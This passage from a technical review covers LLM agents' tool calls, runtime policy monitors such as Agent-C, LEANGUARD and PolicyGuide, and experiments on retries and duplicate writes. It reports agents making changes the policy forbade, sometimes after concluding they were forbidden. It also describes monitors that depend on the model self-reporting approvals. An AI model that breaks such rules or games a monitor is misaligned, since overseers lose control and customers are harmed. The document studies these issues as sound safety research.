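Sigdel and Baral varied the tool descriptions. They wrote one set of rules for each tool and generated both a prose description and a JSON Schema from it, so that the two contained the same information. A third version used the schema and returned structured error messages about the faulty field. The agent had 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps to diagnose a software fault.

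Their pilot used eight tasks and a single model, a version of Qwen2.5 with only half a billion parameters. It never finished a task:

| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and structured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that could not run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that did not help | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks finished | 0 | 0 | 0 |

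The schema cut malformed calls by about a third, and structured error messages did not reduce them further. The four step limits average seven steps, and the errors in the table total 6.9 per run with prose and 6.8 with a schema, so almost every step went wrong in either case. The schema seems mainly to have turned malformed calls into well-formed but useless ones.

The pilot shows little more than that this one model wrote fewer malformed calls when it had a schema. The rise in unhelpful calls doesn't show that schemas made the model choose worse, because only valid calls could be counted as unhelpful, and some of those calls might otherwise have been malformed. The pilot also doesn't show that structured errors are useless, since a more capable model might be able to act on them.

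### Does the format make answers worse?

Some researchers suspect that a required format harms the model's reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with JSON and other formats on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and similar models of the time. The models generally did worse on reasoning tasks in the stricter formats, although JSON often helped when they only had to choose a category. Part of the loss came from the order of the output. In a task about the last letters of names, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not affect the answer.

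Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the prompts were unequal. One JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" without mentioning JSON or the fields it should fill in. Kurt wrote new prompts and reran three tasks on one of the same models, Llama 3 8B. Structured output then scored slightly higher on all three, with the largest gain from 73 to 77 percent. Kurt's company develops software for structured output, and that gain amounts to six answers on a test of 150 questions, but the objection about the prompts still holds.

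A test of Google's Gemini supports the same conclusion. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (undated), Gemini scored 97.2 percent on a puzzle about shuffled objects when it answered in free text, and 86.2 percent when the schema appeared in the API's settings but not in the prompt.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format in the prompt from the effect of constrained decoding. Six open-weight models answered the same questions in free text, with a prompt that requested a format, and with that prompt plus constrained decoding. The format request alone lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6.

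Most of the loss disappeared when the model first answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second request. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. Letting the model think before it answered improved results in 43 but worsened them in 11. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proposed a one-pass method in which the model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token, after which the constraint applies.

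Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or no performance when answering in JSON. But when Lee and colleagues constrained GPT-5.4-nano to XML, its mathematics score fell by 59 points because the model filled the answer field with placeholder text.

The most recent contribution includes a proof. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show that blocking invalid tokens changes the probability of the correct answer from p to

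p′ = p / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ),

where Zₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t on the way to that answer. No Z can exceed 1, so p′ is never smaller than p. Masking can make a wrong answer more likely too, as it did for the 84-dollar refund in the earlier example.

The proof assumes that the format allows the correct answer and that the constraint leaves the model's earlier reasoning unchanged. Tool calls can break the first assumption, for example when the host forces a `refund_order` call before Lena has given an order number. The second assumption fails when the model has to reason inside a JSON field, because the constraint then affects the reasoning. This may be why Lee and colleagues still measured a small loss from constrained decoding.

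Nguyen and colleagues also tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. With identical prompts and formats, constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding. The gains were most consistent when the schema also narrowed the answer, for example to exactly four letters.

Tam and colleagues' original finding therefore seems to have been mostly about prompts and older models. The newer evidence is still narrow, because the closed models that Lee and colleagues tested are mostly small, cheap versions and the tasks were mathematics, science, logic and writing. They warn against extending their results to function calling. OrderBench is closer to a tool call, and the best model scored 1.7 points lower on it in strict mode, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

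### Choosing tools in plain language

*Natural Language Tools* (2025) removes JSON from tool selection. The model writes YES or NO after each tool in a list, and ordinary code reads the answers. This raised accuracy from 69.1 to 87.5 percent.

*The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (Somma, Plante and Premji, 2026) repeated the experiment with 14 models. Plain language scored 62.3 percent with 51 errors, while structured calls scored 47.4 percent with 755 errors.

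Three models account for much of this gap. Mistral 7B, which has no built-in tool calling, and a Qwen3 model together produced 627 of the 755 errors. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 18.8 percent with structured calls, which Somma and colleagues suggest may reflect how their software connected to it. Without these three models, the average advantage of plain language falls to about five points. GPT-5 did almost equally well both ways, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with structured calls (82.1 percent, against 48.3 percent with plain language, on incomplete data).

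None of the tools took arguments, so the experiment tests only whether a model picks the right tools. A shop would still need some typed format for the order number and the amount.

### Writing a program instead of single calls

In *programmatic tool calling*, the model writes a short program that calls the tools as functions. For Lena's refund, it might write:

```python
user = find_user(email="lena@example.com")
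order = get_order(order_id="W1047733")

if order["customer_id"] == user["id"] and order["delivered"]:
    refund = refund_order(order_id="W1047733",
                          amount_cents=order["lamp_price_cents"],
                          reason="damaged")
    if refund["status"] == "succeeded":
        send_email(to="lena@example.com", subject="Your refund",
                   body="We have refunded the broken lamp.")
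```

The program fixes the order of the calls and sends the email only if the refund succeeds. It takes the amount from the order record, which the fixed list of calls described earlier couldn't do. Programs can also contain loops and error handling.

In OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model writes JavaScript and OpenAI runs it. The application decides which tools the program may call and still runs its own tools. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes running the model's code in a container, where the code can filter results before they reach the model's context.

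*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with JSON calls on 14 Anthropic and OpenAI models released between November 2024 and July 2026. The main test used 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a standard function-calling benchmark. Models using programs wrote one script per task, which called typed Python functions. An answer was correct if it contained every required call with the right arguments.

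Programs did at least as well as JSON calls for 11 of the 14 models. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra gained the most, 10.6 points each. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost 20 to 27 points, because they wrote the characters `\n` where their scripts needed real line breaks, and the scripts failed with a syntax error. The averages depend heavily on these three models:

| Test | All 14 models: JSON / programs | Without those three: JSON / programs |
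|---|---|---|
| Main test (309 tasks) | 78.6 / 77.0 | 78.0 / 82.3 |
| Chains of 2 to 20 calls (52 tasks) | 87.9 / 85.3 | 87.6 / 89.7 |
| 7 to 48 independent calls (32 tasks) | 96.0 / 98.2 | 95.2 / 98.6 |
| Only the relevant tools on offer (31 tasks) | 83.6 / 72.6 | 82.7 / 78.9 |
| 128 tools on offer (31 tasks) | 81.3 / 78.1 | 80.1 / 79.5 |

Leaving out the three models favours programs, but it keeps a problem with line breaks from affecting the comparison of interfaces. With the other 11 models, programs scored about four points higher on the main test. The results on the smaller tests are less clear, because one task in the last two rows is worth about three points.

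Patel and colleagues emphasize that adding tools lowered the accuracy of JSON calls by 2.3 points and raised the accuracy of programs by 5.5. But programs started from a much lower score, and JSON calls were still slightly more accurate with all 128 tools available.

Programs had a clearer advantage when a task needed very many calls. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all the required calls when a task needed up to 70, but never when it needed 100. It managed all 100 when it wrote programs, and GPT-5.6-Sol did so with either format. Programs were also faster on chains of calls for 13 of the 14 models.

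The experiment didn't test whether programs use returned values correctly, because each function only returned the arguments it received. In one chain, the circumference of a circle becomes the side of a square. The function didn't return the circumference, so the model's program calculated it and passed the number on. This limitation matters for refunds because an agent can't calculate the price of Lena's lamp and has to read it from the order.

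The tool descriptions in BFCL v4 are also somewhat repetitive. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found that 16.7 percent of the benchmark's distinct tool descriptions closely resembled another, compared with 2.8 percent on real MCP servers.

The providers also report gains, mostly on finding information. Anthropic reports better results on two web research benchmarks. *advanced tool use*, a copy of a post by Anthropic's engineers, reports 37 percent fewer tokens on complex tasks and a rise from 25.6 to 28.5 percent in knowledge retrieval. Its example is a search for employees who exceeded their travel budgets, in which a program reads more than 2,000 expense items and returns two or three names. If such a program fails, the host can simply run it again, because it has only read data.

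### What a program leaves unchecked

The refund program above fails to check whether the shop has already refunded the lamp, but every call in it is valid and it runs without an error. A program makes the order of the calls explicit, but the model still chooses that order, and neither Python nor JavaScript checks it against the shop's policy.

The host can still apply a runtime monitor if the program's calls pass through the application, as they do for an application's own tools in OpenAI's version. The program then needs code to handle calls the monitor blocks. Without a monitor, a mistake can affect more actions than it would with single calls. For example, a loop over 200 orders with a faulty condition could issue 200 wrong refunds before the model reads any of the results.

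Error handling in code the model writes can help or do harm. If the code catches a timeout and calls `refund_order` again, the retry is unsafe, as described earlier, unless both calls carry the same idempotency key.

A program can also stop halfway. If it crashes after issuing the refund and the host reruns it from the top, Lena gets a second 42 dollars. Patel and colleagues couldn't observe this, because their functions changed nothing and they scored any script that crashed as zero correct calls. Zero is accurate for the syntax errors in their tests, because Python rejects those scripts before running any of their code. But when a program crashes partway through in a real shop, the effects of its earlier calls remain.

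## Experiments on the order of calls

The simplest way to give an agent rules about the order of calls is to put them in its prompt. τ-bench tests agents this way in a simulated shop and a simulated airline, with a second language model playing the customer. The shop's policy, for example, requires the agent to identify the customer by email, or by name and zip code, before doing anything else.

### What the final state hides

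τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, grade agents mainly by comparing the final database with a prepared answer, as described earlier, although some tasks also require certain actions or messages.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 conversations between simulated customers and two GPT-4.1 models. Two people labelled 120 of them and found 11 in which the agent made a change that the policy forbade. The benchmark's own grading marked all 11 as failures. A language model that judged them from the transcripts passed all 11, apparently because the conversations ended politely.

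But the final database doesn't show whether the agent skipped a check. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet cancelled a customer's duplicate flight reservations and earned a perfect score despite breaking procedural rules. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) studied such hidden failures in the airline tasks. According to Im, they found them in 8 to 17 percent of the calls that changed data.

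The prepared answers can also be wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that several of the original airline tasks conflict with the airline's policy, including cancellations without a qualifying reason. An agent that follows the policy may fail these tasks.

### Agents that are only told the rules

In Im's tests, the GPT-4.1 agents made a forbidden change in 19.3 percent of airline conversations and 0.8 percent of shop conversations. The airline's tasks more often require the agent to refuse.

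Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, tested a newer model, GPT 5.4, and added τ²-bench's third domain, a telecom company whose agent helps customers repair their phone service. They also estimated how much of each policy prescribes a sequence of steps:

| Domain | Share of policy that is ordered | Tasks solved in a single run | Tasks solved in all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4.7% | 64.0% | 46.0% |
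| Shop | 3.6% | 80.0% | 59.6% |
| Telecom | 54.0% | 38.4% | 19.3% |

The model did worst in telecom, where order mattered most, but telecom is also harder in other ways. For instance, the customer has to carry out some steps on their own phone, so the agent can only give instructions and check the result.

A second experiment isolates the effect of telling the agent the order of steps. Kang and colleagues turned each policy into a graph of steps and put the graph in the agent's prompt. The share of tasks solved in all four runs rose only from 25.0 to 32.5 percent on 40 telecom tasks, and fell from 57.5 to 35.0 percent on 40 shop tasks. When a separate copy of GPT 5.4 used the same graph to track progress and tell the agent its next step, the shares were 67.5 percent on telecom tasks and 72.5 percent on shop tasks. With a separate copy that had only the original policy text, they were 35.0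 and 57.5 percent, so the extra model calls alone don't explain the gain.

GPT 5.4 is older than the GPT-5.6 models that Patel and colleagues tested, so these scores may understate what current models can do.

Models break rules for different reasons. According to *The Agent Knew* (2026), open-weight agents on τ²-bench usually broke the policy because they hadn't checked whether an action was allowed, and rarely went ahead after concluding that it was forbidden. Older closed models sometimes did go ahead, and the paper's test on their published airline transcripts included 60 such cases. A rule that forces the agent to look up an order first may help when the agent hasn't checked, but stopping an agent that has already concluded the action is forbidden requires something that can reject the call.

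One option is to train a second model to refuse calls. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that such a guard reduced successful attacks by 40 to 44 percent compared with putting the policy in the prompt, and rejected fewer legitimate requests.

### How Agent-C checks a call

Agent-C, the runtime monitor by Kamath and colleagues whose `before` rule appeared earlier, uses logic instead of a second model. Suppose the shop requires the agent to identify a customer before reading an order. As a `before` rule, this translates into

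∀t [ tool(t) = `get_order` ⇒ ∃t′ < t ( tool(t′) = `find_user` ∧ output(t′) ≠ "not found" ∧ owner(t) = output(t′) ) ].

In words, every step t that reads an order must come after a step t′ that found the customer who owns that order. Agent-C looks up the owner in the shop's database through read-only functions that the tools' developers supply.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, an *SMT solver*. This is a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together. Here it determines whether the trace, including the new call, could still be part of some complete trace that obeys the rules:

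| Trace so far | Proposed call | Owner in the database | Can the rule still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | `get_order("W1047733")` | u_381 | No, because nobody has been identified |
| Empty | `find_user("lena@example.com")` | Not needed | Yes |
| `find_user` returned u_381 | `get_order("W1047733")` | u_381 | Yes |
| `find_user` returned u_381 | `get_order("W1047734")` | u_502 | No, because the order isn't Lena's |

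No later call can repair the first or last row, because the rule concerns only earlier steps. Under an `after` rule that requires an email after every refund, however, the solver accepts the refund because an email could still follow. If the agent tries to finish without sending one, Agent-C adds a marker meaning that no more calls will come, and the solver finds a contradiction. Agent-C then ends the run with an error, and Lena gets no email. Agent-C's proof of compliance covers only runs that end without this error, which is consistent with Schneider's limit on what monitors can enforce.

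When Agent-C rejects a call, the model rewrites part of it or, if the model is closed, resamples the whole call. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C gives the model an error message instead of having it try again. In the shop, Qwen3-8B completed 42.1 percent of tasks with rewriting and 36.5 percent with resampling. Resampling also produced two thirds more output.

### What Agent-C achieved

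Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as cancelling another person's order. *Conformance* is the share of runs that followed the rules, and *harm* is the share in which the agent broke the rules and did what the adversarial customer wanted. The figures are percentages without and with Agent-C:

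| Model and domain | Conformance, ordinary tasks | Task success, ordinary tasks | Conformance, adversarial tasks | Harm, adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 23.5 → 100 | 29.4 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 | 47.1 → 100 | 11.8 → 0 |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 100 | 3.9 → 0 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 | 78.4 → 100 | 2.0 → 0 |

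The paper's main result is that conformance rose from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. The starting figures match an average over all 199 tasks, including the adversarial ones. With ordinary shop customers, both models already followed the rules more than 90 percent of the time.

The paper also reports that overall task success rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5. These figures don't match its detailed results. Weighting the two domains by their number of tasks gives a rise from 66.1 to 69.3 percent for Claude and from 61.0 to 64.3 percent for GPT-5.

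Part of this gain may come from counting a completed task as a success only if the agent also followed the rules. For example, a run in which the agent refunds the right lamp without identifying Lena counts as a failure. If Agent-C makes the agent identify her first, the run becomes a success, although Lena gets the same 42 dollars either way.

### AgentSpec and DynaGuard

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with two other systems. In AgentSpec, a programmer writes rules that each specify a trigger (such as a proposed refund), conditions to check, and an action to take if the check fails. DynaGuard is a language model that reads a policy in ordinary English and judges whether the agent is following it. In these tests, both systems rejected any call they found in violation.

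The comparison covered only Qwen3 models. These are the results for the largest, Qwen3-32B:

| System | Shop: conformance | Shop: task success | Airline: conformance | Airline: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

DynaGuard rejected so many calls that the agent completed fewer shop tasks than it did without a monitor. DynaGuard also allowed some violations, including an attempt to read an order before identifying the customer. The agent completed slightly more airline tasks with AgentSpec than with Agent-C, even though it broke the rules more often.

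Kamath and colleagues argue that AgentSpec's rules can't refer to the state of the tools. In one test with Qwen3-14B, AgentSpec identified the customer correctly but then let the agent try to open somebody else's order. Their explanation is plausible, but they wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better ones.

Agent-C is also slower. An average ordinary task took 480 seconds with Qwen3-32B, compared with 333 seconds without a monitor.

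### What the 100 percent means

Agent-C's conformance is perfect largely because its design prevents any call that breaks a rule from running. This score therefore reflects whether the software works as intended more than how the model behaves. The score also depends on the rules and on the information Agent-C receives.

For example, τ-bench's policy requires the customer's approval before the agent changes an order. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records this approval in the trace. Because the model calls this tool itself, the rule guarantees only that the model reported an approval, which the customer may not have given.

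The checks also assume that no other process changes the tools' data, so they don't cover the earlier case of an employee refunding the lamp while the agent works.

Finally, the shop and the airline have few rules about longer sequences. Most of their procedural rules are simple prerequisites, such as identifying the customer, which a monitor can check when the agent proposes a call. The telecom tasks would be a harder test.

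### Monitors from 2026

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to replicating Agent-C's main result, although it tests different software. Its monitor's rules can require that something happened at the previous relevant step, that it happened at least once before, or that a condition has held ever since some earlier event. A proof in Lean shows that the monitor applies these rules correctly.

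The experiment tested five Qwen models on 278 tasks from all three τ²-bench domains. Without the monitor, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, compared with none when it was running.

But task success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 percent when the monitor only refused calls, and to 70.9 percent when it also explained why. The drop to 70.9 percent could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Sankar and colleagues measured task success separately from rule-following, so turning a rule-breaking success into a compliant one didn't raise their monitor's task-success score. This may partly explain why Agent-C's results look better.

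Sankar and colleagues also handle approval more strictly. An approval must come from the host and match the exact call, and it works only once. But in the experiments, another language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded approvals incorrectly.

Im shows how a monitor can fail if it loses part of the trace. GPT-4.1-mini checked each proposed change before it ran, and in the strictest setting, repeated rejections ended the conversation. The checks didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes in any of the four combinations of model and domain. With GPT-4.1 in the shop domain, results were worse under the strictest setting in 17 pairs of runs and better in 4, but this difference wasn't significant after correcting for multiple tests.

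Im traced two of the bad outcomes to missing information. To save space, the checker received at most the last 20 messages, or 8 if they were long, and only the first 800 characters of each. In one conversation, the message identifying the customer was no longer included, so the checker rejected legitimate requests on the grounds that the customer was not authenticated. In the other, the order's status was cut off because it began at character 950 of a message.

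A record may also never have included the information a rule needs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked recorded runs against a general rule that risky actions, such as payments and deletions, need earlier approval. The rule flagged 29.3 percent of 123 harmless runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, and 79.2 percent of those in the banking tasks. These recordings contain no approvals, so the rule flagged every risky action, whether or not anyone had approved it.

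### Who writes the rules

Someone has to turn a written policy into formal rules, and a monitor will enforce any mistakes they make. One appears in Agent-C's own example. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card." Kamath and colleagues translate this as

```text
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
  || contains(payment, "gift_card")
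```

and call it a faithful translation. But the second condition only checks that the payment method's name contains "gift_card", not that the customer has such a card. τ-bench's refund tool rejects payment methods that aren't in the customer's profile, so the mistake does no harm there. With another shop's tool, it might.

Language models can write the rules too. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the policy, the list of tools and an example, and had it write rules for the shop. With these rules, Qwen3-8B reached 100 percent conformance and 42.1 percent task success, the same as with the handwritten rules.

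The one machine-written rule that Kamath and colleagues print, which covers reading a customer's profile, is less reassuring. The handwritten version requires the profile to belong to the customer whom the agent has identified, while Claude's accepts any customer number. Claude also added six conditions, each requiring the agent to read a profile before a certain kind of change to an order, but joined them with "or", so the agent has to satisfy only one. An agent that never changes an address satisfies the condition about address changes, and can then cancel an order without reading a profile. Kamath and colleagues consider both versions correct and say that rules for other tools cover the extra checks. Even so, identical benchmark scores don't show that two sets of rules are equivalent.

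Sankar and colleagues had a model draft their 45 rules and then corrected them by hand. They acknowledge that their proofs can't catch mistakes in this step. The proofs show that the monitor follows the formal rules, but not that those rules match the written policy.

Researchers have found several ways to catch such mistakes:

- **Compare two versions.** *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compared its airline rules with a reference set and found one missing: customers can't pay for flight changes with a travel certificate. The two sets had behaved identically on the benchmark's recorded conversations, so replaying those would not have revealed the gap.
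- **Replay correct actions.** The same paper ran the benchmark's 49 correct changes through its rules, and the rules blocked none of them. This can reveal rules that are too strict, but not rules that are missing.
- **Write the checker again.** *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) reimplemented its rules independently and found a mistake in the original program. That program matched calls to results by identifiers that most τ-bench recordings reuse, so it had paired some actions with the wrong results.
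- **Have a model look for violations.** Sankar and colleagues' judge flagged 88 conversations that their monitor had allowed. Some involved requirements missing from the formal rules, but in others the judge itself was wrong.

### What a blocked agent does next

A blocked call is useful if it leads the agent to take the missing step. In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B tried to read an order before identifying the customer, and Agent-C blocked the call. The model then identified the customer by name and zip code and completed the exchange. In another example, a customer demanded a refund to PayPal instead of the original card, and the agent passed the case to a human.

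Such recoveries were uncommon in Sankar and colleagues' tests. When the monitor only reported that a call had not run, agents later met the missing requirement and completed 5.5 percent of the blocked actions. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 9.1 percent. The blocked actions include some that the agent should never complete, so a perfect agent wouldn't score 100 percent. Without an explanation, some models repeated blocked calls, including Qwen3.5-2B, which made 271 blocked calls for only 141 different actions.

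Software can sometimes correct a blocked call. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 calls that the monitor had blocked because of an argument's value, and their program found a permitted alternative for 88 of them. Most often, it redirected a refund to the original payment method. The replay took place after the conversations had ended, so the agents never received the corrections. A permitted call may also not be what the customer wants. For example, someone who asked for a PayPal refund may prefer to keep the goods if the money can only go back to the card.

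*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes responses beyond allowing or blocking a call, including pausing, asking a person and undoing an earlier action. Tallam has not yet tested the full system on a live agent benchmark.

A monitor can also act when the agent tries to stop. *FIRE* (2026) does this for agents that use computers. If an agent has started a server in a way that won't survive the end of its session, the monitor tells it to restart the server properly and check that it responds. A similar rule could remind the shop's agent that Lena's email is still due, but the agent could ignore the reminder.

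In telecom tasks, checking the agent only when it proposes a change is often too late, because much of the procedure consists of questions and instructions. Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard, which checks each proposed change and reports what is missing. It raised the share of telecom tasks that GPT 5.4 solved in all four runs only from 19.3 to 20.2 percent. Their own system, PolicyGuide, gives the agent its next step before each reply and raised the share to 61.4 percent.

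But PolicyGuide blocks only the first unauthorized change after each customer message, so an agent that ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call can still make the change.

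## Experiments with lost replies, timeouts and retries

In the experiments described so far, the agent always learned whether its call had worked. Other experiments withhold or falsify that information. The largest one described here is LIMBO, which Li built for *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (September 2026), the source of the two earlier propositions on read-backs and idempotency keys. Li ran 25,930 episodes, each one attempt by an agent at one task.

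### How LIMBO works

LIMBO simulates six services for publishing social media posts, charging customers, managing tickets, sending email, storing data and deploying software. Li wrote twelve task templates, such as billing several customers or announcing a release on two platforms, and filled them in with different names and amounts. In most episodes, LIMBO makes one chosen write go wrong in one of twelve ways. A hidden ledger records every effect the services produce, including those the agent later undoes, so a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it.

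Li uses *contract* to mean what a service guarantees about repeated writes and about reads. In LIMBO's original version, only two of eleven non-idempotent writes accept an idempotency key. Some reads show a new write at once, others lag by two or three minutes, and one social platform has no way to list posts. LIMBO's refund tool rejects a second refund of the same charge, so Lena's `refund_order` is more like LIMBO's email tool, which sends another email on every call.

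The agent can also wait, ask a simulated human operator, or finish with a report that lists any operations it is unsure about. The operator always knows what happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes.

Four kinds of fault matter most for the results:

| Fault | What the agent sees | What happened | What would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | A timeout | The service carried out the request, but its reply was lost | Check, find the effect and carry on |
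| Late commit | A timeout | The service carries out the request later, 90 seconds after the agent sent it in the main version | Repeat with the same key, or ask the operator |
| Redelivery | Success | The network delivered the request twice, and the service acted on both copies | Attach a key to the first request |
| Partial batch | A timeout | The service saved only the first half of the rows | Check, then send the missing rows |

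The other faults include timeouts on requests that never ran, server errors that may hide a completed write, and plain failures such as a rate limit. Li confirmed that agents couldn't tell from a timeout what had happened. When two episodes differed only in the hidden outcome, the agents' first actions matched in 87 percent of pairs, compared with 82 percent for two runs of the same episode.

### When checking works

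Li tested nine models in a simple agent loop. Six of them count as frontier models in the analysis, and these almost always checked the records before repeating a write. The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate:

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error after a completed write | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit | 56% | about 70% |
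| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

(Li left the ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the averages because a usage quota kept it from finishing all its episodes.)

The frontier models did repeat requests when necessary. When a request had never run, agents completed the task in 99 percent of episodes and created a duplicate in only 0.6 percent.

The same check fails when the original request takes effect late. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 posted an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and posted it again. The original also went out, 90 seconds after the agent had sent it, and the agent reported the task as completed. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault in the same task but asked the operator, and the announcement appeared once.

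Waiting a little before the second attempt didn't help either. The agent created a duplicate in all 123 late-commit episodes where it waited at least a minute before repeating the write. Nearly all of these agents were using reads with a known lag. They waited out the lag, counting from the timeout, but didn't allow for the time the request itself might still take.

When a call is redelivered, the agent sees no error to react to. The frontier models all had duplicates in 74 or 75 percent of the redelivery episodes, so the figure mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's writes are unsafe to repeat and accept no key, and it would change with a different set of tools.

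### Model, contract or agent program?

Li fitted a statistical model to predict which episodes contained duplicates, and divided the variation it explained among three factors:

| Factor | Faults that a read-back can resolve | Late commits and redelivery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Contract | 30% | 81% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% |

Li had planned to analyse all these faults together and added the split later. The combined analysis attributed 36 percent to the contract and 9 percent to the model. The split makes sense, but the 8 percent figure probably understates what a model can do about late commits, because the same column includes redelivery, where no model gets a warning. On late commits alone, the duplicate rate ranged from 25 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 72 percent for Grok 4.7.

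A separate experiment compared the simple loop with three production agent programs, GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. The choice of program explained 3 percent of the variation for faults that a read-back can resolve and none for the others. Li had predicted that it would explain at least 10 percent. Duplicate rates ranged only from 26 to 30 percent. But all the programs received the same added instructions and could use only LIMBO's tools, which removed some of the differences between them.

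### Keys on every write

Li then changed the contract so that every non-idempotent write accepted a key, and described the new parameter in the tool's documentation. Agents attached keys in 98 percent of episodes without further prompting, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The last column below adds a *guard*, a program between the model and the tools that attaches keys automatically and checks before it lets a write through again. The figures cover four models, including a weaker one:

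| Fault | Original contract | Keys on every write | Keys and guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Server error after a completed write | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Partial batch | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The remaining duplicates came from how agents used the keys. In 432 late-commit episodes, the agent repeated the write with its original key, and none of these produced a duplicate. In 56 others, the first attempt had no key, and 68 percent of them ended in a duplicate. In two more, the agent made a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both created duplicates. Li's remedy, described earlier, is to have the host's code, not the model, supply the key.

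Warnings in the documentation were much less effective than keys at preventing duplicates. Adding a sentence to each write's description saying that it wasn't idempotent barely changed the duplicate rate, which went from 22 to 24 percent. Removing the sentences about how long reads lag raised the rate from 22 to 34 percent. MCP's `idempotentHint` gives the same kind of information as the added warning, so reading it may not make a model behave more safely.

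### Waiting instead of using keys

Li also tested waiting, the remedy described earlier for writes without a key. Software held back each repeated write for a set time, plus the lag of the read, before checking whether the first attempt had taken effect. *Exactly-once success* means that the agent finished the task and never caused a duplicate, even one it later undid. Each cell gives this percentage and the average length of an episode in simulated minutes:

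| Policy under late commits | Every delay 90 seconds | Delays from 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 39% (2.9 min) | 34% (2.8 min) |
| Wait 60 seconds | 43% (3.2 min) | 42% (2.9 min) |
| Wait 120 seconds | 99% (3.8 min) | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% (6.2 min) | 67% (6.1 min) |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% (49.9 min) |
| Keys on every write | 91% (0.9 min) | 92% (0.9 min) |
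| Keys and guard | 93% (1.5 min) | 94% (1.5 min) |

When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds worked better than using keys, because the software always waited long enough, while agents sometimes misused their keys. The delays in the second column have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a sizeable share of them are very long. A one-hour wait was long enough for only 82 percent of the delays in that column and made the average episode last 50 minutes.

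No delay in LIMBO exceeded two hours, so a rule that waited slightly longer than that should have prevented nearly all the duplicates. But a real host seldom has a known limit on delays, and Lena would have to wait two hours for her refund.

### When the agent can't check

Agents created fewer duplicates when they had no way to read back a write than when they could check it. When a fault hid a completed write, frontier models created duplicates in 13 percent of episodes without a read-back path, compared with 28 percent where reads were up to date and 31 percent where they lagged. Agents that couldn't check asked the operator in 87 percent of episodes. Agents that could check usually trusted the result of the read, even though it couldn't show a request still in transit.

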